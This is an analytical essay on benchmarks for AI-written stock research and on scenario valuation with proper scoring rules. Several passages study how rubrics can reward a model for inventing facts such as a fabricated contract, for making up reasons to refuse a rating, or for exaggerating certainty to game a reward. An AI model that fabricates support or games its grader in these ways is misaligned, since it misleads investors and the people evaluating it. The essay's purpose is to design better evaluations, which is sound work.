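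On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 61.4% and Meta's Muse Spark Open with 61.3%. These are the final results for this version of the benchmark, which Vals AI has since replaced with v2.1. Vals AI also reports how often an answer passes every check. The best model did so on just over half of the questions, though the page lists the figure as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another.

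Scores varied widely by type of question. The top score was 84.8% on earnings analysis but only 34.5% on financial modelling, where a small early error can make the final number wrong. Vals AI describes a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, that built a valuation with nearly correct figures and still failed most of the checks. Grading this strictly is harsh but defensible when a valuation has a known answer, but in an investment report, a target price of 108 dollars instead of 110 would make little difference to the reader unless it changed the rating.

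Dealbreakers also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes on scores. If the judge wrongly decided that a real catalyst in Answer C was invented, the 8-point penalty would lower the answer's score to 0.80, while the dealbreaker would lower it to 0. With three dealbreakers and a judge who is right 95% of the time on each, a faultless answer would still get zero about one time in seven, assuming independent errors.

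### Taking away only what the invention earned

*Hedge-Bench* (Cho, Huang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes invented facts less drastically. Its 102 tasks come from recorded phone calls in which two professional hedge fund analysts discuss a company they both know. The rubric for each task lists the points those analysts made, grouped into themes. A judge first checks every factual claim against the files the model cites. If a point in the answer rests on a claim that isn't in the files, the answer gets no credit for that point but keeps the credit for its other points.

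Before the deduction, Claude Haiku 4.5 covered 50.9% of the experts' points and GPT-5.5 covered 52.4%, so a grader that only checked whether each point was present would have rated them about equal. After the deduction, Haiku had 36.9% and GPT-5.5 had 49.7%.

Hedge-Bench also addresses noncommittal hedging by instructing models in every prompt to take a clear position instead of surveying both sides, and to deal with the strongest evidence against that position. The scoring is more lenient, since an answer that covers every theme can get 3 out of 4 without taking a position. Only the last point requires the answer to reconcile conflicting evidence in a single conclusion. In practice, even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only 1.92.

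Cho and colleagues praise Finance Agent v2 as the strongest rubric so far for numerical modelling, but object that it grades factual correctness and not the quality of the model's argument. A rating should be graded on both, because an analyst can get every figure right and still draw a poor conclusion.

The table applies these approaches to the illustrative rubric, assuming that the judge catches half of all fabrications. It compares the honest but evasive Answer A with Answer D, which adds a rating and valuation based on an invented contract.

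| Treatment of an invented fact | Answer A | Answer D on average | When inventing pays |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 8-point penalty | 0.575 | 0.90 | Always |
| Loss of the points that rest on it | 0.575 | 0.79 | Unless the judge catches every case |
| Dealbreaker | 0.575 | 0.50 | If the judge catches fewer than 42.5% of cases |
| Dealbreaker, with another for a missing rating | 0 | 0.50 | Unless the judge catches every case |

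Taking away the affected points only returns Answer D to its original score, so the model loses nothing by inventing facts. A dealbreaker for invented facts works better because it puts at risk the 23 points earned without them. Adding the second dealbreaker, which gives zero to any answer without a rating, removes that deterrent for a model that can't support a rating, because it would get zero for leaving the rating out anyway.

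### When declining to rate is right

Finance Agent v2 largely avoids this problem through its choice of questions. Vals AI requires every question to have one unambiguous correct answer that a good analyst could work out from the available sources, so it is fair to give a model zero for declining to answer. But a wrong answer also gets zero, so the scoring doesn't reward a model for admitting uncertainty instead of guessing.

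A stock rating has no correct answer that an expert could write down in advance, and sometimes an analyst has good reason not to give a rating. For example, a company may have withdrawn its accounts after discovering fraud, or a model may have no access to recent filings. On the additive rubric, a refusal that explained its reason could earn about as many points as Answer A. If a missing rating were a dealbreaker, the same refusal would get zero, while a confident guess might still score points.

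The model could also satisfy the dealbreaker by writing "hold" and setting the target at the current price. The reader would learn less from this than from the honest refusal, because she would wrongly believe that the analyst had valued the company and found the price about right.

One remedy is to give a justified refusal some credit. Suppose a supported rating earns 1, an unsupported one earns 0 and a justified refusal earns 0.4. To get the highest average score, a model should then give a rating only if it estimates more than a 40% chance that the rating is supported. Developers can raise the credit for refusing if they worry more about invented support, or lower it if they worry more about evasion.

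The dealbreaker would then apply to reports that give neither a rating nor an adequate reason for omitting one. This resembles FINRA's rule for firms that stop covering a company. Answer A would still fail, since "it depends on the investor" doesn't explain why nobody can value the share. But a model could learn to invent reasons for refusing as easily as it invents contracts, such as by claiming a company hasn't published accounts when it has.

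PRBench's practice of writing a rubric for each question could help check a model's excuse for not giving a rating. Experts could include some questions with enough evidence for a rating and others with a crucial document removed. Each question's rubric would state whether a rating was possible, so the judge would not have to assess the excuse from scratch.

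## Deep FinResearch Bench: grading the analysis but not the recommendation

Researchers can check a share recommendation against the price a few months later, although no expert can give the correct rating in advance. In Deep FinResearch Bench, which JPMorgan Chase published in April 2026, Haque and colleagues grade each report twice. A language model grades the written analysis, mostly under instructions to ignore the recommendation, and a set of formulas compares the target price with the later share price.

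The two grades stay separate, so good writing can't make up for a bad call. In the comparison, one firm's professional analysts wrote the best reports by a clear margin, but their directional accuracy after six months was lower than that of all four AI systems.

### One hundred professional reports and their AI counterparts

Banks usually reserve their research for clients, so Haque and colleagues used a paid Yahoo Finance subscription, which carries reports from two research firms they call Firm A and Firm B. They drew 25 companies at random from the S&P 500, all in information technology, financials or health care. For each company, they collected both firms' reports from the weeks before two quarterly earnings announcements in fiscal 2025, 100 reports in total.

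Four commercial deep research agents then wrote reports on the same companies and quarters. These agents plan a research task, search the web repeatedly and write a long report with citations. OpenAI's agent ran on o3, Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's on Grok 4 and Perplexity's on Sonar Reasoning, all models from 2025. A short prompt produced less comprehensive reports, so Haque and colleagues had o3 derive a detailed outline from each firm's reports and gave the outline to the agents.

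### What the judge must ignore

GPT-5 grades every report on comprehensiveness, coherence, assumptions and analytical depth, using a separate prompt for each and a four-point scale from Poor (1) to Excellent (4). The prompts for comprehensiveness and analytical depth exclude the "investment recommendation" from grading, and the assumptions prompt excludes "investment merit". The coherence prompt has no such exclusion, but it is about contradictions within the report.

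A judge that graded recommendations might reward the ones it agreed with, which is a good reason not to grade them. But the comprehensiveness prompt lists twelve parts that a full report should have, and a buy, hold or sell rating isn't among them. None of the four prompts lowers the grade of a report that values a company carefully but makes no recommendation.

The prompts limit grades for many faults, including uncited claims, inaccurate dates and repetition. These are the rules that bear most directly on hedging and conviction:

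| Dimension | What limits the grade | What Excellent requires |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fair at most if the valuation doesn't follow from the company's operating figures | Scenario or sensitivity analysis, and a comparison with peers |
| Coherence | Fair at most for an unaddressed contradiction; one level lower if bull and bear arguments are not reconciled with the base-case valuation | Explicit links between sections and no contradictions |
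| Assumptions | Fair at most without quantified sensitivities or scenarios | Quantified scenarios for every important assumption |
| Analytical depth | Good at most without quantified scenarios | Several quantified scenarios, and conditional takeaways for investors |

The coherence rule on bull and bear arguments discourages noncommittal hedging. The prompt gives the example of a bank whose base case has interest income rising steadily, while the bear section warns that rate cuts would hurt it. The analyst has to explain why the base case still holds despite that risk, not just list the arguments on each side.

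Of the three fictional answers about a 100-dollar share, Answer C, the buy with three weighted scenarios, would do best under these prompts. To get the top grades, it would have to tie the values of 70 and 150 dollars to particular sales or margins. Answer A, which leaves the decision to the investor, can get no more than Fair for comprehensiveness, because it has no valuation, or for assumptions, because its scenarios have no numbers.

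Answer B, the buy based on an invented contract, also gets no more than Fair for assumptions, since it has no scenarios. But it could get Good for depth, because the contract would count as a causal explanation of future growth. The prompts restrict the judge to what is in the report, so an invention that fits the rest of the text doesn't lower the grades, and Answer B could score higher than Answer A. Deep FinResearch Bench checks the agents' claims against their citations separately, but this doesn't change these grades.

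Answer A would do much better if it valued the share at 70, 110 or 150 dollars depending on demand, justified each figure and called 110 the base case, even if it still concluded that the decision depends on the investor. It could match Answer C on all four dimensions, because the prompts ask for neither probabilities nor a rating. The written grades therefore penalise lazy hedging, but an answer can hedge and still get full marks if it includes enough numbers.

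### Turning a target price into a rating

The outcome measures are harder to escape. Haque and colleagues divide the target price by the current price and assign the rating themselves:

- buy if the ratio is 1.10 or more
- sell if it is 0.90 or less
- hold if it is in between

Under this rule, the careful version of Answer A counts as a buy, regardless of the recommendation in its last paragraph. Similarly, a report labeled "hold" counts as a sell if its target implies one. A report without a target has no ratio, and Haque and colleagues don't explain how they treat such reports.

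One weakness of the rule is that it uses the same thresholds for every company. Haque and colleagues give an example of how some professional analysts set theirs, with a wider band for shares whose value is more uncertain. The first three rows below are from that example, and the last two columns convert all four rows to a share trading at 100 dollars.

| Uncertainty | Buy if the price is below fair value by | Sell if the price is above fair value by | Lowest fair value for a buy | Highest fair value for a sell |
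|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 18% | 20% | $122 | $83 |
| Medium | 28% | 30% | $139 | $77 |
| High | 38% | 40% | $161 | $71 |
| Benchmark's fixed rule | 9% | 11% | $110 | $90 |

The less an analyst trusts her valuation, the bigger the discount she needs before she recommends buying. Her doubt then affects the decision without replacing it, and a later price can still count against the rating. On this scale, Answer C's target of 110 makes it a hold even at low uncertainty. Answer B's target of 160 makes it a buy at low or medium uncertainty, but is one dollar too low for a buy at high uncertainty.

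Analysts can also use wide bands to avoid committing to a view. An analyst who labels every company highly uncertain will rate a share she values at 100 dollars a hold at any price from about 62 to 140 dollars. A grader could test the labels by checking whether the shares labelled highly uncertain later moved more than the others.

If any analysts in the sample used bands like these, the fixed rule turned some of their holds into buys or sells, and their directional accuracy includes calls they never made. Haque and colleagues present the bands as a strength of professional reports but don't use them in scoring.

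### Scoring the target and the call

Haque and colleagues check prices three and six months after each report. A target counts as a hit only if the price is at or beyond it at the end of the period, the stricter of the two common definitions. Only buys and sells have a hit condition, so an analyst can't score a hit with a target of 101 dollars on a 100-dollar share. These periods are short for at least some of the agents' reports, which gave 12-month targets.

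Two further measures describe the size of the error. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the target and the later price, as a percentage of that price. Mean bias keeps the signs of the errors, so it shows whether targets are too high on average. A forecaster whose targets were 30% too high on one share and 30% too low on another would have a bias of zero and an absolute error of 30%.

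Directional accuracy excludes hold recommendations and doesn't compare a share's return with the market's. A buy recommendation counts as correct if the share gains 2% while the index gains 10%, and a model that always recommends buying will get a score equal to the percentage of shares that went up.

The fourth measure, Signed Recommendation Loss, does compare each share with the S&P 500. Let e be the share's return minus the index's return, and let s be +1 for a buy, 0 for a hold and −1 for a sell. The printed formula is

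loss = |e| × [sign of e ≠ s] + 0.33 × |e| × [s = 0 and |e| > 5%]

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. According to the text around the formula, the first term penalises wrong buys and sells, and the second penalises holds on shares that moved a lot. But the formula doesn't do that. The sign of e is +1 or −1 whenever the share and the index part ways, so it never equals the 0 that stands for a hold, and a hold pays the first penalty as well as the second.

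If a share beats the index by 8%, the two readings give these losses in percentage points:

| Rating | As the text describes it | As the formula is printed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buy | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | 2.64 | 10.64 |
| Sell | 8 | 8 |

In the printed version, a hold gets a larger penalty than the worst possible call on large moves, and the same penalty as a wrong call on smaller ones. An analyst with no idea about a share would therefore do better to choose buy or sell at random, because the average penalty for a random call is half the move, while the penalty for a hold is at least the full move.

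On the other reading, holding is often the safest choice. Suppose a share moves more than 5% in either direction, and a buy or sell call has probability p of being right. The average penalty is (1 − p) × |e| for the call and 0.33 × |e| for a hold, so the call is better only if p exceeds 67%. A hold has no penalty on moves of 5% or less, so an analyst who doesn't know how far the share will move needs an even higher p. If small moves made up a fifth of all the movement, the threshold would be about 74%.

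If a developer used this loss as a training reward, one version would teach a model to hold unless it is unusually sure, and the other would teach it never to hold. Haque and colleagues don't say which version produced their results. In the version the text describes, choosing 0.33 means deciding how much evasion to tolerate. Raising it to 0.5 would lower the threshold for large moves to 50%.

Another option is to treat a hold as a forecast that can be right or wrong. *Fin-Bias* (2026) sorts outcomes into bullish, bearish and neutral, and counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the outcome. A model then gains nothing by predicting neutral unless the share price barely moves. But all mistakes count the same, so holding a share that rises sharply is as bad as selling it. Three small open models scored between 35% and 38% on this test after additional training, compared with 33% for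 random guessing.

### The best-written reports did not have the best calls

The table shows the main results for Firm A and the agents that followed its format.

| Author | Written quality (1–4) | Right direction, 3 months | Right direction, 6 months | Target hit, 6 months | Mean bias, 6 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Firm A's analysts | 2.84 | 64.5% | 53.3% | 40.0% | +3.6% |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 72.7% | 61.9% | 57.1% | +8.4% |
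| Perplexity | 2.12 | 68.3% | 71.8% | 56.4% | +11.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 63.3% | 76.9% | 46.2% | +4.3% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 51.4% | 61.8% | 44.1% | +25.1% |

The analysts scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the best agent on comprehensiveness, coherence and depth. On depth, they averaged 3.73 and Gemini averaged 3.00. Haque and colleagues found that the analysts explained what drove a company's results, while the agents mostly described the results or repeated other people's reasoning.

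Deep FinResearch Bench also describes a clear difference in how professional reports and agents handled uncertainty. One professional report on a company with a dominant search engine gave a bear case of $175, in which regulators damage its search business, and a bull case of $266. An agent gave a single target of $210, which it reached by combining a valuation of $213 with "the potential for some multiple expansion", meaning investors might pay more for each dollar of earnings. Multiple expansion should have raised the target above $213, so the stated reasons don't support $210.

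Some agents contradicted themselves between sections. One report assumed that a bank's revenue would grow by 8% a year, while its own table implied almost 10%. Haque and colleagues suspect that the agents research each section separately and don't reconcile the figures.

The written grades also have oddities. Firm A's analysts averaged only 1.91 for assumptions, below Fair and Gemini's 2.00, even though Haque and colleagues praise professionals for this part of the work. The comprehensiveness prompt may favour Firm A, because its list of expected sections, which includes "economic moat" and "bulls / bears", matches the contents page of an agent's report in Firm A's format almost item by item. Firm B's analysts averaged 1.96 for written quality, not far above the 1.78 of the best agent that followed their format.

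Firm A's analysts forecast companies' financial results more accurately than the agents did, but they weren't consistently better at picking the direction of the shares. Their revenue forecasts were off by about 11%, against 19% to 25% for the agents, and their errors on operating and net income were also the smallest. Their Signed Recommendation Loss at three months was 3.6 points, slightly lower than any agent's. At six months it was 7.0 points, worse than the 5.2 for OpenAI's agent.

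The contrast is even sharper for GPT-4o, an older model that Haque and colleagues gave web search but not the other components of a research agent. Its reports in Firm A's format averaged 1.50 for quality, so anyone choosing among these systems by written grade would have rejected it. But it had the best record on direction, with 84.2% of its calls right at six months, and the smallest error in its target prices, 12.5%.

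All five sets of targets in the table were too high on average, Grok's by far the most. The bias was smaller at six months than at three for all five, falling from 10.0% to 4.3% for OpenAI's agent. The targets hadn't changed, so share prices must have risen in between. Rising prices make buy recommendations look good regardless of the quality of the analysis. Haque and colleagues don't report how always recommending buy would have done, which makes 76.9% hard to judge.

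A low bias can also hide large errors. Firm A's average bias at six months was only 3.6%, but its average absolute error was 30.2%.

### Few calls, and reports written after the event

The gap between 53.3% and 76.9% is based on very few calls. The percentages fit 16 correct calls out of 30 for Firm A's analysts and 20 out of 26 for OpenAI's agent. If both had the same skill and all calls were independent, a gap this wide would occur about one time in ten. But the calls aren't independent, because most companies could appear twice and all the shares were exposed to the same market.

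Firm B's analysts covered the same companies in the same quarters and got 83.3% right at six months, more than any agent in the main comparison for that firm. Professional analysts therefore rank either worst or best, depending on the firm. The figure for OpenAI's agent also varies. In the comparison with GPT-4o, Haque and colleagues give it 66.7% at six months instead of 76.9%, without explaining the difference.

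The agents also differed in how often they made a call. The three-month percentages are consistent with about 22 calls by Gemini and 41 by Perplexity, out of up to 50 reports each. The other reports were presumably holds or had no usable target. Gemini was more accurate, but Perplexity made more correct calls, about 28 compared with Gemini's 16.

The most serious doubt is that the agents may have used information the professionals didn't have. They wrote their reports after the professionals had published theirs, and sometimes after the company had announced its earnings. Their prompts included an instruction to use only information from before the professional report, and Haque and colleagues found that nearly all the citations complied. But an agent can read a page without citing it, and a page with an old date can contain newer information.

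El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this happens. For 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, they searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one result contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. Some sites had updated old articles, and others showed recent headlines next to them.

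They then had a model forecast 93 of the questions for which a page gave away the answer. They graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% gets 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most.

Removing the later pages isn't quite enough because, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, a search engine may rank old pages using later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pre-pandemic pages still prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only later.

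Newer models have the same problem. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 86 research assignments with a cutoff date and access to the open web. In 57% of the runs, the model received sources dated after the cutoff. One query for pages from before 24 March 2026 returned Tesla's actual second-quarter deliveries, which the model had to forecast. The effect was modest. Its forecasts scored 40.9 out of 100 with the open web and 37.7 with a database that blocked later documents.

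It is therefore unclear how much hindsight helped the agents in Deep FinResearch Bench. Their poor revenue forecasts suggest that they didn't simply copy the results. But one of the agents, Gemini Deep Research, looked much worse in a study that ruled out hindsight. In *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?*, Pan, Cui and Yang (2026) collected 2,845 forecasts that it made between May and October 2025, before the outcomes were known. The forecasts covered Nasdaq 100 companies over a week, a month or a quarter.

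Pan and colleagues found that the forecasts were no more accurate than chance at any horizon. Haque and colleagues had found 72.7% accuracy at three months for Gemini's agent. The two studies used different shares and prompts, but Pan and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it is based on more than a hundred times as many forecasts. They also found that Gemini's outlook followed the tone and prominence of its sources, neither of which predicted returns. A fact check wouldn't catch this form of unsupported conviction, because every source could be real.

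To test GPT-5's written grades, experts graded 32 reports, all produced by agents, using the same instructions as GPT-5. Their agreement with GPT-5 shows that it can apply the instructions much as an expert would, but not that it grades professional reports correctly or that clients would value what the instructions reward.

### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Deep FinResearch Bench with 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, whose rubrics do cover the recommendation. One dimension measures whether the conclusion follows from the analysis and the client's instructions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 84.4 out of 100 on it. A report that values a share well above its price but doesn't recommend buying it could lose points on this dimension.

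Newer models still analyse better than they forecast. With the date-locked database, Astra led overall with 68.1 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 66.9. Astra scored 78.9 on research tasks but 52.5 on forecasting and modelling. In one assignment, Astra, Opus and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had to forecast Tesla's deliveries, revenue and profit margin. All three got the full 50 points for their supporting analysis and none of the 50 for their forecasts, which were all off by more than the rubric allowed.

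Jiang and colleagues also simulated trades in 20 cases, buying a share when a model's forecast was above analysts' estimates and betting against it when the forecast was below them. Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, sixth in the overall ranking, returned the most, at 8.5%. Opus returned 6.4%, and always buying would have returned 1.2%. With 20 cases from 11 companies, the order of the models could easily be luck, but always buying provides a baseline that Haque and colleagues' accuracy figures lack.

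Zhang's daily record from 2026 also has such a baseline and is free of hindsight. After 20 trading days, 54.0% of Claude's calls, 53.6% of Gemini's and 56.0% of DeepSeek's were right. In calm markets, unanimous buy calls were right 8.6 percentage points more often than shares in general rose. After a fall in the market, the difference was 7.0 points. That is some evidence of skill, but much less than an accuracy of 77% would suggest.

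Jiang and colleagues also found that their own rubric rewarded unsupported conviction. They asked a small Qwen model to forecast revenue for Amazon's cloud business, with a range. It answered 37.0 to 39.6 billion dollars, but the actual figure was 42.2 billion. The forecast still earned 15.8 of 100 points because the rubric gave credit for a narrow range, whether or not the range was right.

They rewrote the question to ask for a range with an 80% chance of containing the result, and scored width and accuracy together. The Qwen model's new range again missed the result and scored zero. Astra's range of 38.5 to 42.5 billion contained the result but scored only about 3 of the 15 points, because a range that wide is of little use to an investor.

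## Bull, base and bear scenarios with probabilities

An 80% range for next quarter's revenue shows how unsure a forecaster is, but an investor still has to work out what it means for the share's value. In a scenario valuation, the analyst does this by valuing the share in a bull, a base and a bear case, giving each case a probability, and comparing the weighted average with the current price. The three cases show both the upside and the downside, and the comparison leads to a rating that can prove wrong.

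Studies of human analysts suggest that the width of the range between bull and bear values is informative about risk. They offer much less evidence on the scenario probabilities, because the researchers mostly had data only on the values.

### From three values to one rating

*Probabilistic Approaches in Valuation*, a textbook chapter by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran, divides scenario analysis into four steps. The analyst picks the two or three factors that matter most to the company's value, decides how many scenarios to build around them, estimates the company's cash flows in each, and assigns probabilities.

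The scenarios have to cover everything that could happen, or their probabilities won't add up to one and you can't compute an expected value. Each scenario also has to be feasible. A bull case that combines the fastest growth with the highest margins may describe a company that can't exist, since a firm may have to cut its prices to grow that fast.

Damodaran's worked example is the American bank Wells Fargo in early 2009, in the middle of the banking crisis.

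| Scenario | Probability | Return on equity | Cost of equity | Value of the bank's equity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick return to normal | 10% | 18.9% | 9% | $126.3 billion |
| Slow return, stricter capital rules | 60% | 15.0% | 10% | $81.6 billion |
| Long crisis, harsh capital rules | 30% | 12.0% | 11% | $53.6 billion |
| **Weighted average** | | | | **$77.7 billion** |

The weighted average was 17% higher than the bank's stock market value of 66.6 billion dollars. In the worst case the shares were heavily overpriced, but Damodaran warns against rejecting an investment for that reason alone. The average already includes the worst case, so an analyst who also rejects the investment because of it counts the same risk twice.

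Damodaran adds that the result is sensitive to the probabilities. With Haque and colleagues' 10% threshold for a buy, an analyst would have to move 16 percentage points of probability from the middle case to the worst case before Wells Fargo became a hold. The fictional Answer C, which values a 100-dollar share at 70, 110 or 150 dollars, has no such margin.

| Bear / base / bull | Expected value | Rating |
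|---|---:|---|
| 20 / 50 / 30 | $114.00 | Buy |
| 25 / 50 / 25 | $110.00 | Buy |
| 26 / 50 / 24 | $109.20 | Hold |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | $106.00 | Hold |

Answer C sits exactly on the buy threshold, so moving even one percentage point of probability from the bull case to the bear case turns the buy into a hold, and no analyst can tell a 25% chance from a 26% one. The rating is still useful if the report states how close it is to a hold. Answer C could add that with weights of 30/50/20, the share would be a buy only below about $96.

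A report should also state whether its target price is the base case or the weighted average. In Answer C both are 110 dollars. If the weights were 30/50/20, the base case would still be 110 dollars but the average would be 106. A report that used the base case as its target would then recommend a buy, even though its own probabilities supported a hold.

### Three cases in every Morgan Stanley report

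Morgan Stanley was the first brokerage to require its analysts to publish scenarios. According to Chen, Li and Yang (2025), in *Subjective Expectations for Variance and Skewness*, the bank's European research department introduced the practice in 2003 under Juan-Luis Perez. Perez became global head of research in 2006, and from January 2007 every analyst at the bank had to publish a bull and a bear value alongside the usual target.

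The bank was responding to the uncertainty that followed the dot-com crash and the September 11 attacks, and to regulators' growing interest in Wall Street research. It also wanted its reports to stand out from competitors' and to avoid the "false precision" of a single number. To make sure analysts took the framework seriously, the bank tied their performance reviews and pay to using it.

Analysts who gave bull and bear values still had to commit to a view. Bochkay and Joos (2017), in *Looking under the hood*, explain that an analyst could show conviction by narrowing the gap between the two values, or by moving the target towards the case she thought more likely. Readers can check both the gap and the target against the later share price.

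The bank has also used the cases to choose shares. Its analysts suggested almost 50 companies for Morgan Stanley's *Vintage Values 2021*, a list of picks to hold for a year. The selection committee paid particular attention to the skew of each company's bull and bear values, which is roughly how the possible gain compares with the possible loss. Morgan Stanley's *Top Pick* describes a separate, optional label that analysts can give a high-conviction idea, so the bank evidently didn't regard three scenarios as a substitute for a firm call.

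Few other analysts used this format at first. Hashim and Strong's *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?* found fewer than 30 reports a year with bull and bear cases in a large research database for 1999 to 2004. In the paper's 2008–2009 sample, Morgan Stanley wrote three quarters of such reports.

### What the ranges predicted

A bull and a bear value can be far apart because the company is risky or because the analyst is timid. Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2016), in *Can analysts assess fundamental risk and valuation uncertainty?*, tested which it was, using Morgan Stanley reports on American companies from 2007 to 2010. Their measure is the spread, which Bochkay and Joos define as

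spread = (bull − bear) / average of bull and bear

Answer C has a spread of 80/110, or 0.73, which is close to the average of 0.69 in the 4,336 reports on 624 companies that Bochkay and Joos collected for 2007 to 2012.

Joos and colleagues found that analysts gave wider spreads to companies with riskier operations. Wider spreads also predicted larger changes in a company's fundamentals and larger valuation errors, meaning that the share price ended up further above or below the analyst's estimate. The analysts therefore tended to give wide ranges to companies that were in fact hard to value.

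In INSEAD Knowledge's *Thinking in Scenarios Improves Forecasts*, Joos writes that scenarios make forecasts more accurate and less biased, but also that the Morgan Stanley analysts' base cases stayed optimistic throughout the study period. The second claim is easier to defend because every analyst at the firm had to use scenarios in those years, so the data include no analysts working without them for comparison.

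The optimism shows up in where the target sits inside the range. Bochkay and Joos measure this as tilt:

tilt = (base − bear) / (bull − bear)

Tilt is 0.5 when the base case is halfway between the bear and bull cases, as in Answer C, and rises as the base case approaches the bull case. The average in their sample was 0.55. They take the measure from Joos and Piotroski (2017), who found that when analysts forecast a rise in the price, a target closer to the bull case was followed by lower returns and by prices that fell further short of the target. When analysts forecast a fall, tilt did not predict either outcome.

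Tilt is also the nearest thing to a probability in most of this research. Chen and colleagues, with 22,162 Morgan Stanley reports on 1,537 companies from 2007 to 2016, assumed that each share would end the year at either its bull or its bear value. They then solved for the probability p that would justify the analyst's target:

p × bull + (1 − p) × bear = target

If the target is the base case, p equals the tilt. Joos and Piotroski's result therefore suggests that analysts who expected a rise implied too high a chance of the bull case. The method doesn't show whether stated probabilities are calibrated. Because it leaves out the base case, it would infer a 50% chance of the bull case for Answer C, compared with the 25% stated in the report.

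Chen and colleagues also calculated the variance in returns implied by each analyst's figures. The average was 0.178, compared with 0.186 for the variance that followed and 0.212 for the variance implied by option prices, which include a premium for bearing risk. So the analysts' ranges were about the right width on average, even though their targets are often too high.

But most of that information was available elsewhere. The analysts' variance estimate had a coefficient of 0.45 when used alone to predict later variance. When Chen and colleagues added option prices and past volatility, the coefficient fell to 0.085, which was small but still statistically significant. Similarly, a one-standard-deviation rise in the analysts' implied crash probability raised the predicted chance of a fall of more than 20% by 4.4 percentage points on its own and by 1.2 points alongside the other predictors.

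Unlike these studies, Hashim and Strong compared analysts who used scenarios with analysts who didn't, using 7,692 reports by 964 analysts at 55 brokerages. They matched reports that had bull and bear cases with similar reports that had none, and adjusted for lasting differences between analysts and between companies. They estimated that target price errors would have been 23.7% larger without the scenarios.

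Hashim and Strong also considered whether analysts with poor price targets might publish a range to distract from them, and point out later that the price fell inside it. Some of their evidence fits this explanation, since analysts were more likely to add scenarios when their bank had recently managed a share or bond issue for the company. The gain in accuracy suggests that hiding poor targets wasn't the main reason for adding scenarios. But that result comes largely from one bank that rewarded its analysts for producing them, in two turbulent years, and it may not carry over to a language model that adds three scenarios because a rubric asks for them.

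Analysts also give wider ranges when managers sound gloomier on earnings calls (conference calls about the company's results). In Bochkay and Joos's sample, the average spread was 0.76 after the gloomiest third of calls and 0.62 after the most upbeat third. The tone seems to have been informative, because narrower ranges went with smaller valuation errors. Given Pan and colleagues' results for Gemini, the same can't be assumed of a model.

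### Scoring the probabilities

A stated probability of 25% is a personal belief, and Morgan Stanley (2024) notes that one way to measure such a belief is to see how willing the analyst is to bet on it. A proper scoring rule does something similar with a formula that gives a forecaster the best average score when she reports exactly what she believes.

The Brier score is the best-known example. For three scenarios it is

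Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

where each p is a stated probability, and each o is 1 if that scenario happened and 0 if not. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a certain but wrong one. (The yes-or-no version that El Lahib and colleagues used counts only one of the two outcomes, which makes its scores half as large.)

If the bull case happens, Answer C's 25/50/25 scores

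(0.25 − 0)² + (0.50 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.5625 = 0.875

If the base case happens, it scores 0.375. To see why honesty pays, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be what the analyst really believes. The score she expects is then

expected score = Σ(pⱼ − qⱼ)² + Σqⱼ(1 − qⱼ)

The probabilities an analyst reports don't affect the second sum, and the first is zero only if she reports what she believes. If she believes 25/50/25, her expected score is 0.625 when she reports those probabilities and 1.0 when she exaggerates and gives the base case 100%.

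A scoring rule that seems just as sensible can encourage false certainty. Suppose a developer rewarded a model with the probability it had given to the scenario that happened. With the same beliefs, the honest report would score 0.375 on average and the exaggerated one 0.5, so training would push the model towards exaggeration.

The Brier score barely penalises small distortions. An analyst who believes 30/50/20 but writes 25/50/25 worsens her expected score by only 0.005, yet that change turns Answer C's hold into a buy. If the reward also included even a small bonus for avoiding holds, a model would score higher by distorting its probabilities.

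Scoring also requires knowing which scenario happened, and the price will almost never land exactly on the bull case value of 150 dollars. Suppose the share ends the year at 131. If the boundaries are halfway between the three values, at 90 and 130, the bull case has happened and Answer C scores 0.875. If the analyst can decide afterwards that the bull case starts at 135, the base case has happened instead and Answer C scores 0.375. The report or the grader therefore has to set the date and the boundaries in advance, with no gaps or overlaps between scenarios.

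Setting the boundaries between scenarios by price also avoids arguments about whether a scenario's story came true. Demand might boom as the bull case describes while the share stays at 100 dollars, because investors already expected the boom. An investor who bought because of the bull case would hardly agree that it came true.

The Brier score also ignores the order of the scenarios. If the bull case occurs, an analyst who gave bear/base/bull probabilities of 50/25/25 scores 0.875, the same as one who gave 25/50/25, even though the first put twice as much weight on the bear case, the outcome furthest from the truth. The ranked probability score, another proper rule, accounts for order by comparing running totals of the probabilities. It penalizes the first analyst more, with a score of 0.8125 against 0.625 for the second.

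Even with a good rule, a grader needs a long record. Suppose an analyst gives her bear cases a 25% chance and they really happen 35% of the time. The standard error of the observed frequency after n independent calls is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

With 75 calls the standard error is 0.05, so a gap of ten percentage points is two standard errors, the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously. The grader would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time with 75 calls, and would need about 155 to detect it four times out of five.

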